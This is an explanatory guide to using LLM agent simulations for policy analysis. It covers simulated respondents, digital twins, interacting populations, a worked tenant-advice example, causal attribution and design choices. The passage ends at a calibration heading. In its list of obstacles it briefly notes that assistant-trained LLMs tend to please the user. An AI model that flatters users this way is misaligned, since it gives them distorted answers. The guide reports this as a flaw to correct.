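# Using LLM agent simulations to explore policy options: what they can and cannot inform

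## What an LLM agent simulation of a policy is

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Given a description of a person and a situation, an LLM can write what such a person might answer or do. In an LLM agent simulation of a policy, an analyst uses an LLM to play a group of agents, each representing one person or organisation. The analyst describes a situation without the policy to the agents and records what they choose, then repeats the exercise with the policy in force. The difference between the two sets of choices is the simulated effect of the policy.

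### One run from start to finish

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023, revised February 2026) simulates employers hiring a dishwasher with and without a minimum wage.

The run begins with a persona, the description that makes the LLM answer as a particular person. Here the persona is only a role, an employer with a vacancy. Other personas also include opinions. The same economists gave their agents six political outlooks, from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", when asking whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm.

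The next part of the simulation is the situation, in which the employer must choose between two applicants. One has a year of experience and asks for between $12 and $17 an hour, depending on the version of the scenario. The other has no experience and always asks for $13. The researchers record the wage and experience of whoever gets the job. Because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, they put each version to 43 LLMs, five times each. Repeated answers do not always vary, however. In about half of the combinations of political outlook and shovel price, all 100 answers were the same.

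Then the researchers introduce the policy. Under a minimum wage of $15, any applicant who wanted less now asks for $15. Suppose the experienced applicant wanted $14 and the other wanted $13. Without the minimum, the employer would pay an extra dollar an hour for a year of experience, but now both applicants cost $15.

The last step is to compare the outcomes with and without the minimum wage. With it, the hired worker earned about $1.30 an hour more on average and had about one more month of experience. Each of these differences is a treatment effect, the change an intervention makes to an outcome. When the prompt (the text given to the LLM) also mentioned that the typical wage for the job was $12, the effects grew to nearly $2 and about three months. Because one line of background can change the results this much, anyone judging such a run needs to read the prompt.

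Horton had already run a real experiment on this question, in an online labour market that randomly assigned minimum wages to employers. Employers there shifted towards more productive workers and hired only slightly less. The simulation reproduces the direction of the shift. It can't show whether hiring falls, because the prompt required the employer to fill the post, and that requirement made some of the rise in pay automatic. A policymaker who wanted to know whether a minimum wage reduces employment would need a run in which the employer could choose not to hire.

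### Three forms of simulation

Like the dishwasher employers, simulated survey respondents don't interact with one another. They are the simplest and cheapest form of the method. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) built such respondents from real American surveys. For each human participant, they wrote a short first-person backstory giving the person's ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, and had the LLM continue it with an answer. They call the result a "silicon sample".

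The backstories also correct a bias. An LLM learns mostly from people who write on the internet, and they are not a cross-section of voters. Write *B* for a backstory and *V* for a vote. The overall share of each vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

Argyle and colleagues take P(B), the mix of people, from a representative survey, and use the LLM only for P(V | B), how a person with a given background would vote. This corrects the mix of people but not any errors the LLM makes about how a particular group, such as young rural women, votes.

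A digital twin is an agent built from detailed data about one real person and meant to answer as that person would. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) and gave the LLM each person's transcript. The accuracy of twins is still disputed. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that they estimate the public mood poorly. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which they failed to replicate the views of the people they were modeled on.

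In an interacting population, agents respond to each other, and the outcome arises from many exchanges. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 agents in a small virtual town called Smallville. Each began as one paragraph of description. The software kept a written record of everything that happened to each agent and retrieved the most recent, important and relevant entries. From time to time it condensed these into broader conclusions, and it used both the entries and the conclusions to plan the agent's day. The researchers made one agent want to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the invitation passed from agent to agent, and several turned up at the right time. Later work includes a simulation of social media with one million agents, listed in *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of LLMs in social research.

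### How these differ from older models

Researchers simulated societies long before LLMs existed. In an agent-based model, many agents act and react, and their choices together produce the outcome. Traditionally, the modeller writes the rules for those choices by hand. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, each household moves if too few of its neighbours are like it. Divided neighbourhoods can form even when every household would accept a mixed one.

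Interacting LLM populations keep the structure of an agent-based model but replace some or all of its rules with an LLM. Simulated respondents and digital twins usually don't interact, so they are closer to a survey than to an agent-based model.

Hand-written rules cannot cover every interaction in an open world, and agents that follow them cannot do anything the rules leave out, as Park and colleagues point out. Qu's *No Humans Were Harmed in the Making of This Paper*, an essay for a student prize at MIT, repeats Horton's complaint that the researcher programs the agents and then observes them doing as programmed. LLM agents escape only part of this problem, although Qu believes they escape it, because the researcher still decides what they know and which options they have, as the dishwasher prompt illustrates. Rules also have the advantage that anyone can read one, change it and see what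 follows, whereas the reasons behind an LLM's choice are much harder to inspect.

Governments already use another kind of simulation, tax and benefit microsimulation. It takes the records of real households, calculates each one's taxes and benefits under current law and under a proposed reform, and adds up the differences, with weights that make the sample represent the country. EUROMOD does this for the member states of the European Union. In the basic version, nobody changes their behaviour, so it estimates the reform's immediate cost and who gains or loses. Some versions add responses, such as changes in working hours, that economists have estimated from past data. An LLM would not improve the arithmetic and might get it wrong, but it could help with a question that the arithmetic leaves out, such as whether people entitled to a new benefit would understand the letter about it and apply.

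| Type of model | What represents a person | Where choices come from | Do agents affect each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated survey respondents | A short persona | The LLM | No |
| Digital twins | Detailed data on one real person | The LLM | Usually not |
| Interacting LLM population | A persona and a record of past events | The LLM, within an environment the modeller designs | Yes |
| Rule-based agent-based model | A set of characteristics | Rules the modeller writes | Yes |
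| Tax and benefit microsimulation | A real household's record | Fixed behaviour, or responses estimated from past data | Usually not |

### Why policymakers want such simulations

When a country raises its minimum wage, no one can observe what would have happened that year if it hadn't. This unobserved outcome is called the counterfactual, and every claim about a policy's effect depends on an estimate of it.

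Experiments that assign people to a policy at random give the most reliable estimates of its effects, but many policies cannot be tested this way. Qu gives the example of ending affirmative action in university admissions, where an experiment could do lasting harm to the applicants it disadvantaged. A trial that halved the number of American H-1B work visas would raise similar objections, as well as legal ones. Even a permissible experiment may take years. Economists have long used models instead. Horton and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who in 1980 described artificial economies as laboratories for policies too expensive to try on real ones.

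Those artificial economies have trouble representing behaviour that depends on how people interpret a situation. Many school systems, for example, assign places with an algorithm that uses each family's ranking of schools. Economists analyse these algorithms with game theory, but Qu notes that parents often misunderstand them, swap advice and rank schools tactically, sometimes in ways that make no sense. A conventional model can include confusion, rumour or distrust only if someone first expresses it as a number.

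A researcher can describe a situation to an LLM in words instead of equations. Horton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard equation for how people divide money between themselves and one other player. Its two parameters set how much weight a person gives to the other's payoff when ahead and when behind. If half of the players turn out to be friends, the economist has to add assumptions and estimate the parameters again, and the equation doesn't work for three players. With an LLM, the researcher can make either change by adding a sentence to the prompt. The drawback is that an LLM will return an answer for almost any scenario, even if its training text contained very little about it.

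### The case for the method

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the proponents' case most fully in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Their goal is simulated data that is accurate and verifiable enough to use as if it came from human subjects. They accept that results so far fall short of this, but argue that the remaining obstacles are tractable and that researchers have barely begun to work on them.

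Simple methods have already had some success in predicting how people respond. Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023, predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. After an adjustment for measurement error, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for predictions by laypeople. Where expert forecasts were available, they were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Hewitt told Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, that GPT-4 was equally accurate on studies published after its training, so memory of published results doesn't seem to explain its success. In the digital twin study, agents predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as those people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Another team trained an LLM further on data from 160 psychology experiments, and it outperformed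 existing models of human cognition.

Progress is the next part of the argument. On Hewitt's measure, two versions of GPT-3 scored −0.09 and 0.25, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.82. Better LLMs, in other words, made better simulators without anyone designing them for the purpose. Most studies, meanwhile, have used only a few of the available techniques. Anthis and colleagues name five obstacles and suggest remedies for each:

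- Answers vary too little. Long interviews in the prompt can add human variety.
- Answers misrepresent some social groups. Richer background can displace stereotypes.
- LLMs trained as helpful assistants tend to please the user. Asking the LLM to predict as an expert, instead of playing the person, may reduce this.
- An LLM may match human answers by quite unhuman means. Research into the inner workings of LLMs may expose such cases.
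- Accuracy may not carry over to new settings. Researchers can test for this with data that no LLM has seen.

Horton and colleagues point out that trained social scientists are surprisingly poor at forecasting the results of interventions, so a simulation can be far from perfect and still improve on the judgment a policymaker would otherwise use.

This case is serious, and it is strongest for uses well short of choosing a policy. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend today's simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a wrong answer does little harm. They class large policy experiments as "human-impossible" and place them among the most difficult applications, to be checked in part by testing individual components on real people. The best evidence, Hewitt's, comes from experiments in which people typically read or watch something and then answer questions, whereas a policy works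 over months or years through prices, officials, neighbours and enforcement. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that current simulations are weakest at representing such processes, because their builders mostly check whether agents sound human. For example, a simulation made only of conversations may have no way to represent a policy's effect on the probability of an audit.

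### Origins

Researchers still use the designs from the founding papers, but the accuracy figures are for LLMs that nobody would choose today. Argyle and colleagues released their paper in September 2022 and published it in 2023. Horton circulated his first draft in January 2023 and introduced the name *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational person of economic theory. Park and colleagues followed with Smallville that April. The first two papers used GPT-3, and Horton and colleagues now call their own early results "woefully out-of-date".

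### Who uses and sells simulations in 2026

By October 2026 the field had "multiple hot startups and hundreds of research papers", according to *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026). Recht remains baffled that anyone thinks it a good idea. Much of the money is in market research. Simile, a Palo Alto company that surveys AI "twins" of real consumers, raised $200 million in July at a $2 billion valuation, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). Its clients include Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront. The pharmacy and health company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine, which is close to a public health question. Simile advertises accuracy of 85% to 99%, but these are the company's own figures.

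Its competitor Aaru assigns each agent an age, an income, a postcode and other traits, and draws on data such as card purchases and food orders. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) lists Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer among Aaru's clients. Investors gave Aaru a headline valuation of $1 billion in December 2025, when its annual recurring revenue was under $10 million. To win customers, Aaru reruns surveys they have already done. In a survey by the consultancy EY, 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after inheriting. Among Aaru's agents the figure was about 40%, and Aaru's co-founder says the real figure is 20% to 30%. The agents were closer to that figure than the survey was, but this is weak evidence because the seller picked the question, there was only one, and the LLM's training data may have included reports that heirs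 tend to leave.

Political campaigns are another market. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups made up of simulated voters. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) presents a non-commercial option for researchers. Governments have also begun to build their own tools. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes Echo, which Singapore's public officers use to try out messages on AI personas before release.

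## Deciding what the simulation is asked to show

A public officer in Singapore might test a letter on Echo's personas just to find out which sentence confuses people. If a persona misreads the deadline, the officer can rewrite that sentence, and little is lost if no real reader would have misread it. The same run would be a poor basis for telling a minister how many more people will apply. How good a simulation has to be depends on the claim it will be used to support, so the person commissioning it should decide on that claim before anyone builds an agent.

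### Six claims

In a hypothetical city, many tenants fall behind on rent and end up in court. Officials are considering a new reminder letter and an advice session in which a caseworker helps the tenant agree on a repayment plan with the landlord. They could use simulated tenants to support any of six claims, which the table lists from least to most demanding.

| Claim | Example | What would make it false |
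|---|---|---|
| Raise a question | It is worth asking whether tenants will take the letter for a scam | The problem cannot arise, for instance because caseworkers deliver the letter in person |
| Find a weak point in a plan | Tenants who work days cannot book a session, because the phone line closes at five | Those tenants can easily book another way |
| Rank options | The session prevents more court cases than the letter | The letter prevents as many or more |
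| Forecast the size of an effect | The session cuts the share of tenants who go to court by 5 percentage points | The real cut falls outside a margin of error fixed in advance |
| Attribute an outcome to a cause | These tenants went to court because nobody offered them a session | They would have gone to court anyway |
| Justify a decision | The city should pay for the sessions | The costs exceed the benefits, another option is better, or the plan is unlawful or unfair |

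The first two claims need little validation because people can check them directly. An official can reread the plan or show the letter to a dozen tenants, as they would if a colleague had suggested the idea. But the simulation can miss problems, so real tenants may still have plenty of trouble with the plan even if the simulated tenants had no trouble with it.

These modest claims can still be useful. In *Computational Modelling of Public Policy*, Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues (2018) conclude from their experience of building models for policymakers that the main benefit is often a better understanding of the policy area, rather than the numbers the models produce.

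Ranking options is more demanding, because the simulated tenants have to respond to the difference between two options roughly as real tenants would. An error that affects both options equally leaves their order unchanged, but one that favours either option can reverse it. If simulated tenants read every letter to the end and real tenants throw half of them away, the simulation will overstate how well the letter works. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) tells officials who assess proposed EU laws to quantify a model's uncertainty where they can, because that uncertainty could change the ranking of the options. For an LLM simulation, that means at least checking whether the order stays the same with a reworded prompt and with a different LLM.

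Someone has to decide beforehand how wrong a forecast may be. Otherwise nothing could refute it, and an analyst who predicted a change of 5 points and got 2 could still say the direction was right. Under the UK government's guidance on the quality of analysis, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the analyst and the commissioner agree on acceptable accuracy and margins of error at the start.

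A decision needs more than any simulation can supply. *The Green Book* (UK government, 2026) sets out how British officials should compare spending options. They have to weigh costs and benefits, including those without a price, as well as the risks, the cost to public funds, and who gains and who loses. Even if a simulation predicted court cases exactly, the city might still have a better use for the money.

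The order of the six is only rough. For example, ranking two nearly identical letters may require more accuracy than forecasting the effect of a very large grant to within a few points.

### Why a correct ranking is not a forecast

Suppose the advice session costs $60 a person and each court case avoided is worth $2,000. (All the figures here are invented.) The session breaks even if it prevents 60 ÷ 2,000 = 0.03 cases per person, a drop of 3 percentage points in the share of people who go to court.

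In the simulation, the session prevents 5 cases per 100 tenants, which is worth $100 a person, a gain of $40 after the $60 cost. If it really prevents only 2 cases per 100, it is worth $40 a person and the city loses $20 on each. Across 50,000 tenants, the city would then lose $1 million instead of gaining the $2 million predicted by the simulation. The simulated effect is too large in this example because LLMs tend to overestimate effect sizes.

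Now add the letter, at $10 a person, and suppose that the simulation exaggerates both effects by the same factor of 2.5.

| | Advice session | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $60 | $10 |
| Effect needed to break even | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| Simulated effect | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| Simulated net gain per person | $40 | $20 |
| True effect | 2 points | 0.6 points |
| True net gain per person | −$20 | $2 |

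The simulation ranks the two effects correctly, since the session does prevent more court cases, but the session is still the wrong option to buy. When options differ in cost, ranking them by value requires knowing the sizes of their effects as well as their order.

The same is true whenever one of the options is to do nothing, and the UK government requires officials to keep the current arrangements on every shortlist as a benchmark. Doing nothing adds no cost and brings no gain, so to rank the session against it, the city has to know whether the effect exceeds 3 points.

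British officials would call those 3 points a switching value, the value of a key assumption at which an option stops being worth the money. Calculating it shows how large an error would change the decision. A simulated effect of 5 points supports holding the session only if the simulation overstates the true effect by a factor of less than 1.7. If the simulated effect were 15 points, the session would be worth the money even if the true effect were a quarter of that.

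A commissioner can therefore often ask for a hypothesis, which is narrower than a forecast. For the city, the hypothesis might be: "Among tenants one month behind on rent, adding an advice session to the usual procedure reduces court cases within six months by more than 3 percentage points." This specifies the group, comparison, outcome, period and threshold, so a later trial could show it to be wrong.

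### Necessary and sufficient causes

Someone investigating a bad outcome wants to know whether it would have happened anyway. A treatment effect doesn't measure this, because it describes a whole group. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate the answer from simulations of online communities, adapting a framework that climate researchers use to attribute extreme weather to its causes.

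Their example is a bot that replies to the first uncivil message in a discussion thread and tries to calm things down, a tactic known as counter-speech. They treat the absence of counter-speech as the possible cause of escalation, so *X* is 1 for a thread without it and 0 for a thread with it. *Y* is 1 if the thread escalates to severe harassment and 0 if it doesn't. *Y*₁ is then the outcome a thread would have without counter-speech, and *Y*₀ is the outcome the same thread would have with it.

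The probability of necessary causation is

PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

Take a thread that had no counter-speech and escalated. PN is the probability that it would have stayed civil with counter-speech. The probability of sufficient causation starts from the opposite case:

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

Here the thread had counter-speech and stayed civil, and PS is the probability that it would have escalated without it.

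On a real platform, one of these two outcomes is always counterfactual, so researchers can't observe it. They can still calculate PN and PS from ordinary escalation rates under two assumptions. One is exogeneity, which means that nothing that influences the outcome also determines which threads get the intervention. Real platforms often violate it, for example when communities adopt strict rules because they already have a lot of abuse. A simulation satisfies it by design, since the researcher decides which threads get the bot.

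Monotonicity means that the cause never works in opposite directions on different threads. Here, counter-speech may calm a thread or leave it unchanged, but it never provokes an escalation that would not otherwise have happened. This is a claim about behaviour that no experimental design guarantees. Goyal and colleagues point out that some people may find a bot's reply patronising and become more hostile.

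If both assumptions hold, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of threads that escalate without and with counter-speech, then

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁ and PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀).

In the example, a researcher runs 1,000 simulated threads twice, once without counter-speech and once with it. The share that escalates falls from 30% to 8%. The formulas give a probability of necessity (PN) of 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24.

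Thread counts show where these numbers come from. Without the bot 300 threads escalate, and with it 80 do. Under monotonicity, those 80 are all among the 300, so the bot's counter-speech prevents escalation in the other 220. These 220 are 73% of the threads that escalate without the bot and 24% of the 920 that stay civil with it. The other 76% of those civil threads would have been civil without it.

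Goyal and colleagues recommend PN to moderators, who want to know what caused an incident, and PS to platform designers, who want to know whether an intervention works reliably. But a designer who asks how often the bot would prevent escalation in a thread that would otherwise escalate needs the 0.73 figure, which is PN in this set-up. If the researcher had called counter-speech the cause and civility the outcome, the same figure would have been PS. Readers of such a figure therefore need to know which event counts as the cause, or to have the figure explained in plain words.

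If monotonicity fails, both formulas give lower bounds. Suppose the bot provokes some of the 80 escalations itself. Then fewer than 80 of the original 300 still escalate when it is present, so it must have calmed more than 220. In the extreme case, it calms all 300 and provokes 80 others, which would put PN at 1 and PS at 0.33. A platform would want to know about those 80, but the overall rates don't show them. A researcher can look for them by comparing individual threads, but a single pair of runs is not enough because an LLM's answers vary, and a thread that escalates only with the bot may have done so by chance. Repeating each thread many times under both conditions would distinguish the bot's effect from chance.

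The results also depend on how the outcome is defined. If "escalation" meant any rude reply, the rates might be 70% without the bot and 60% with it, and PN would fall to 0.14. Goyal and colleagues suggest reporting both probabilities over a range of definitions, because a safety team may care about severe harassment and a product team about everyday rudeness. Reporting a range also makes it harder to pick the most flattering definition after seeing the results.

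Attribution comes after forecasting in the list of claims because it requires both rates to be right, not just the difference between them. Rates of 90% and 68% are also 22 points apart, but they give a PN of 0.24 and a PS of 0.69, almost the reverse of the original result.

All these probabilities are simulator-conditional, meaning that they are true of the simulated world, and of the real one only as far as the simulation is faithful. Suppose that on the real platform 30% of threads escalate without the bot and 20% with it. The true PN is then 0.33, although the simulation gave 0.73. Running a million more simulated threads would make the simulation's estimate more precise without correcting this error. Exogeneity doesn't help either, because it guarantees a fair comparison between two simulated conditions, but not that simulated users react to the bot as real users do.

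Goyal and colleagues accept this, and want every such claim to include the words "in simulation". They propose comparing simulated results with the measured effects of real interventions, such as bans, but concede that exact agreement may be unrealistic. A simulator that only ranked those interventions correctly would still be useful for ranking, but not for attributing effects to particular interventions. An untried policy has no measured effects to compare with, and simulators that fit the existing data equally well may disagree about what it would do.

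### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Governments had to decide how much to trust models long before LLMs, and their rules apply well to LLM simulations. The Government Analysis Function requires someone other than the analyst to check every piece of analysis, with more checking when the risk is higher. Risk depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. Methods that are complex or lack a track record need more checking, and analysis that significantly affects the public may too. All three could apply to an LLM simulation of a major policy. Analysis needs less checking when it is one part of a broad body of evidence than when the whole decision depends on it.

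Low risks are tolerable with the checks already planned. For high risks, the analyst has to consider new checks that would make an error less likely. If none are possible, the next step is to consider ending or transferring the risk, and a commissioner who goes ahead anyway should fully understand what could go wrong. The same assessment applies to "black box" models, whose inner workings are hard to see or explain, so an LLM's opacity does not justify a lighter check.

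The city would need only a colleague's review and a few conversations with tenants to revise a confusing sentence in the letter. Before relying on a forecast to release $3 million for advice sessions, it would need independent reviewers and a comparison of the forecast with data on real tenants.

The European Commission's leaflet *Using models for policymaking* (Smits, Listorti and colleagues, 2023) gives policymakers questions to put to anyone who presents them with a model. Its central rule is that people should interpret a model only within its defined purpose and scope. A handout on the same subject, *Models for policy decision-making* (Competence Centre on Modelling and Sense about Science EU, 2021), starts by defining the policy question, then covers the model's data, assumptions, openness and quality, and how clearly its builders explain the results. One of its questions is whether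 the model is being used in a new context, and whether that introduces new limitations.

LLM simulations make this kind of drift easy. Once the city has simulated tenants to test a letter, it can ask them about next year's court cases with one more prompt, and a reader can't tell from the output that they were never checked for that purpose. The Government Analysis Function addresses this by having the analyst give the commissioner a description of what the analysis can and cannot be used for, which the commissioner is expected to follow.

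Those European questions apply to any model, whatever the stakes. In its toolbox, the European Commission separately tells officials to match the effort they put into data and analysis to the likely size of the impacts. If a model contributes substantially to an assessment of policy options, officials must also describe it in an inventory that is normally public.

A decision's reversibility matters as well as its size. The British and European rules on proportionate checking concentrate on size, but the UK government covers reversibility in its advice on risk. It recommends using decision trees, which map a sequence of choices and their possible consequences, to clarify alternatives that are irrevocable or expensive to reverse. It also recommends real options analysis, which examines whether a project can leave room to change course as information arrives. This usually requires probabilities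 for different futures, and the government warns that they can make an analysis look more accurate than it is. That risk would be greater if the probabilities came from an untested simulation.

If the new letter does badly, the city can withdraw it next month. Closing the walk-in advice offices because simulated tenants were happy to use the phone would be much harder to undo, since the leases would lapse and the staff would find other jobs. A simulated preference might be reason enough to change the letter, but the city would need evidence from real tenants before closing the offices.

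Officials can also make a decision easier to reverse, so that the simulation has less to prove. The city could first offer the advice session to 5,000 randomly chosen tenants and compare them with others who were not offered it. If the true effect is 2 points, the city would lose $100,000 instead of $1 million. The simulation would then only have to show that the session is worth testing.

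## Building the simulated population

Suppose the city has chosen its hypothesis about the advice session and needs simulated tenants to test it on. Someone has to decide where the personas come from, which LLM plays them, what the agents can do, which events follow fixed rules, who meets whom, and how many times to run the simulation. Any of these choices can change the result, so a reviewer should ask about all of them.

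### Where the personas come from

The easiest source is census margins, which are totals for single characteristics, such as the share of residents who rent or who are over 65. Margins are public and cover the whole population, but they don't show which characteristics occur together. A builder who draws each characteristic separately can produce someone who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance, an example from *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Census tables that count combinations, such as older women in Ohio, avoid this problem for the few characteristics they include.

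Many builders ask an LLM to invent the rest of each persona. Li, Chen and colleagues tested how this affects simulations of American elections. They drew 1,000 personas per state from census combinations of age, sex, race and state, then had LLMs write three richer versions. The first added facts such as income and occupation, the second also added traits such as party and hobbies, and the third was a free-form description. The census-only personas came closest to the 2024 result. The simulated electorate moved further left as LLMs wrote more of each persona, until every state voted Democratic. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020. Each persona may look believable on its own, so builders can detect the problem only by comparing the whole population with totals they didn't use to build it.

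Each survey record links one real person's circumstances to their opinions. *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents* (2026), for example, turns survey respondents into agents to study the European Union's phase-out of combustion-engine cars. But a survey covers only what its designers asked. A household survey may record a tenant's rent and income but not whether the tenant is afraid of the landlord. Interviews, like those behind Park's digital twins, can capture that fear in the tenant's own words, but they are slow, expensive and harder to keep private.

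Builders can check whether personas matter by giving agents the wrong ones. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a model that predicts people's answers to questions about household finances. The model was correct 74.4% of the time with the right person's profile, 71.2% with no profile, and 69.6% with someone else's. Most of its accuracy therefore came from patterns in how people generally answer.

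The format of a persona can matter more than its content. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates with the other or betrays them. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when given a plain version of a persona, but 23.0% of the time when given a more descriptive version of the same persona. The easiest protection is to write every persona in two or three formats and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them.

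### The LLM and the actions it can choose

*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi et al., 2026) reports 595 simulations of a social network that varied seven design choices. The choice of LLM had the most influence on whether agents came to agree, more than the shape of the network, but it explained only 9% of the variation. Agreement fell in 83% of runs with one LLM and in 36% with another. The researchers had no human data for comparison, so they could not tell which LLM was more realistic.

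A general-purpose chat model is easy to use and needs no training data, but its agents may be too alike. Agents run on one such model, Qwen2.5, all held the same opinion on two of three divisive questions before the simulation started, despite their different personas. After Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues trained the model further on real social media posts, the agents disagreed from the start and changed their minds almost four times as often. This training takes data and expertise that a city may not have, but any builder can survey the agents before they interact. If they are unanimous on a question that divides real people, something is wrong with the LLM or the personas.

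The builder also chooses which actions the agents can take. A short menu makes results easy to count and to connect to fixed rules, but it may leave out the outcome that matters, as it did for Horton's simulated employers, who could not decline to hire. Free-text answers can reveal unexpected responses, but someone has to categorize them. One compromise is to begin with free text, turn the common replies into a menu, and ask real tenants what is missing. When a menu is poor, agents often keep mentioning actions they cannot take when they explain their choices.

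### What follows fixed rules, and who meets whom

Arithmetic and law are better left to rules, as in tax and benefit microsimulation. The LLM is most useful for choices that depend on how someone understands a situation, such as whether a tenant thinks a letter is a scam. Rules also keep decisions traceable, which *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026) treats as central to social policy. Too few rules can allow impossible events, such as tenants spending money they don't have, while too many can make the outcome the same whatever the agents answer.

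Some builders divide the agents, rather than the decisions, between an LLM and rules. *SocioVerse2* (2026) includes a population in which an LLM plays the core users of a Twitter-like network and rules control the ordinary users. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) uses just one LLM agent in Schelling's segregation model. That agent uses the LLM to classify its neighbours, while all the others follow the standard rule. This makes it possible to measure how one LLM agent affects the reliability and cost of an otherwise familiar model.

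If agents interact, the builder has to decide who meets whom. Random meetings are simple and need no data, but real people mostly talk to family, colleagues and neighbours. Settings that look like technical details can also affect the results. Ye and colleagues put 100 agents on a social network and varied the probability that an agent was active in a given round. With all four LLMs they tried, changing this probability affected how much agents kept to others who shared their views. Memory length mattered with three of the four. A builder should either take such settings from data or report results for a range of values.

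Agents in a poorly designed network may also influence each other too little. In the simulations by Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, a biased news account in the best-connected position had no measurable effect on opinions. Anyone using that network to study an information campaign would first have to find out why.

### How many runs to make

When agents influence one another, a run with 1,000 agents is closer to one observation than to 1,000, because a chance event early in the run can affect every agent. Ye and colleagues therefore treated the run as the unit of analysis and did 30 runs for each condition.

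Suppose the city runs its simulation in pairs, with the same tenants given the advice session in one run and not in the other, and the simulated effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The standard error of the average effect is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With 5 pairs it is 1.8 points, so the city could not tell a simulated effect of 5 points from the 3 it needs to break even. With 30 pairs it is 0.7 points, and the city could tell them apart. Running fewer pairs costs less, but if the conclusion reverses when someone repeats the exercise, there were too few.

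### Scale against detail

Each LLM query takes time and money, so a builder with a fixed budget can simulate either a few people in detail or many people roughly. Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) faced this trade-off in *On The Limits of Agency in Agent-based Models* when they simulated the 8.4 million residents of New York City during the COVID-19 pandemic. Querying an LLM about each resident would have taken 8.4 million queries per decision.

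Their solution is the archetype, a group of agents whose prompts would be identical. The full prompt gives an agent's gender, age, region and monthly income, the number of new cases nearby, the length of the pandemic so far and any stimulus payment. It then asks whether the agent will isolate at home and whether the agent will work. Because the census data put ages and incomes into bands, a great many residents share one description. The method has three steps:

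1. Put each archetype's prompt to the LLM several times (three times in the main test).
2. Treat the share of "yes" answers as a probability. Two out of three gives 0.67.
3. For each resident in the archetype, draw "yes" or "no" at random with that probability.

Two residents with the same description can therefore still behave differently. About 400 queries are enough for one weekly decision by the whole city.

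Fixed equations do the rest. The probability that resident *i* catches the virus in one step is

pᵢ = 1 − exp(−β × Sᵢ × share of *i*'s contacts who are infectious),

where Sᵢ is the resident's susceptibility and β measures how easily the virus spreads. Contacts come from household, workplace and mobility data, and an infected contact who has chosen to isolate no longer counts. The simulated case numbers then go into the next prompt, so the agents react to the epidemic they have helped to create.

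Chopra and colleagues compared archetypes with two alternatives. One was a city of agents that followed only fixed equations. The other gave each agent its own LLM query. With a limit of 300 queries per step, this version had only 300 agents, which they scaled up to represent the city. They fitted all three versions to past data and used them to forecast later infections and unemployment.

| Type of agent | Agents simulated | Squared error, unemployment | Squared error, infections |
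|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Fixed equations only | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| One LLM query per agent | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

Millions of simple agents did better than 300 detailed ones, which makes sense for an epidemic because 300 people cannot reproduce a city's contacts. The advantage of archetypes over fixed equations is less certain. The infection equation for the rule-based agents had no term for choosing to isolate, so a handwritten rule such as "stay at home when cases rise" might have reduced this advantage. In a separate check, the archetypes' willingness to work rose and fell with real employment data in only three of New York's five boroughs. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM's training data may have included information about the period.

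Archetypes leave out everything that isn't in the description. A New Yorker caring for a sick parent has the same probability of isolating as anyone else of that age, gender, region and income. Adding a characteristic with four levels multiplies the number of archetypes by four, so the builder has to choose the few characteristics that matter most to the policy. For the city, these might be the size of the debt and the tenant's working hours. Tenants deciding whether to book a session affect one another much less than people spreading a virus do, so the city would probably gain more from describing each agent in detail than from simulating millions of them.

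### Calibration, and what the LLM adds to it

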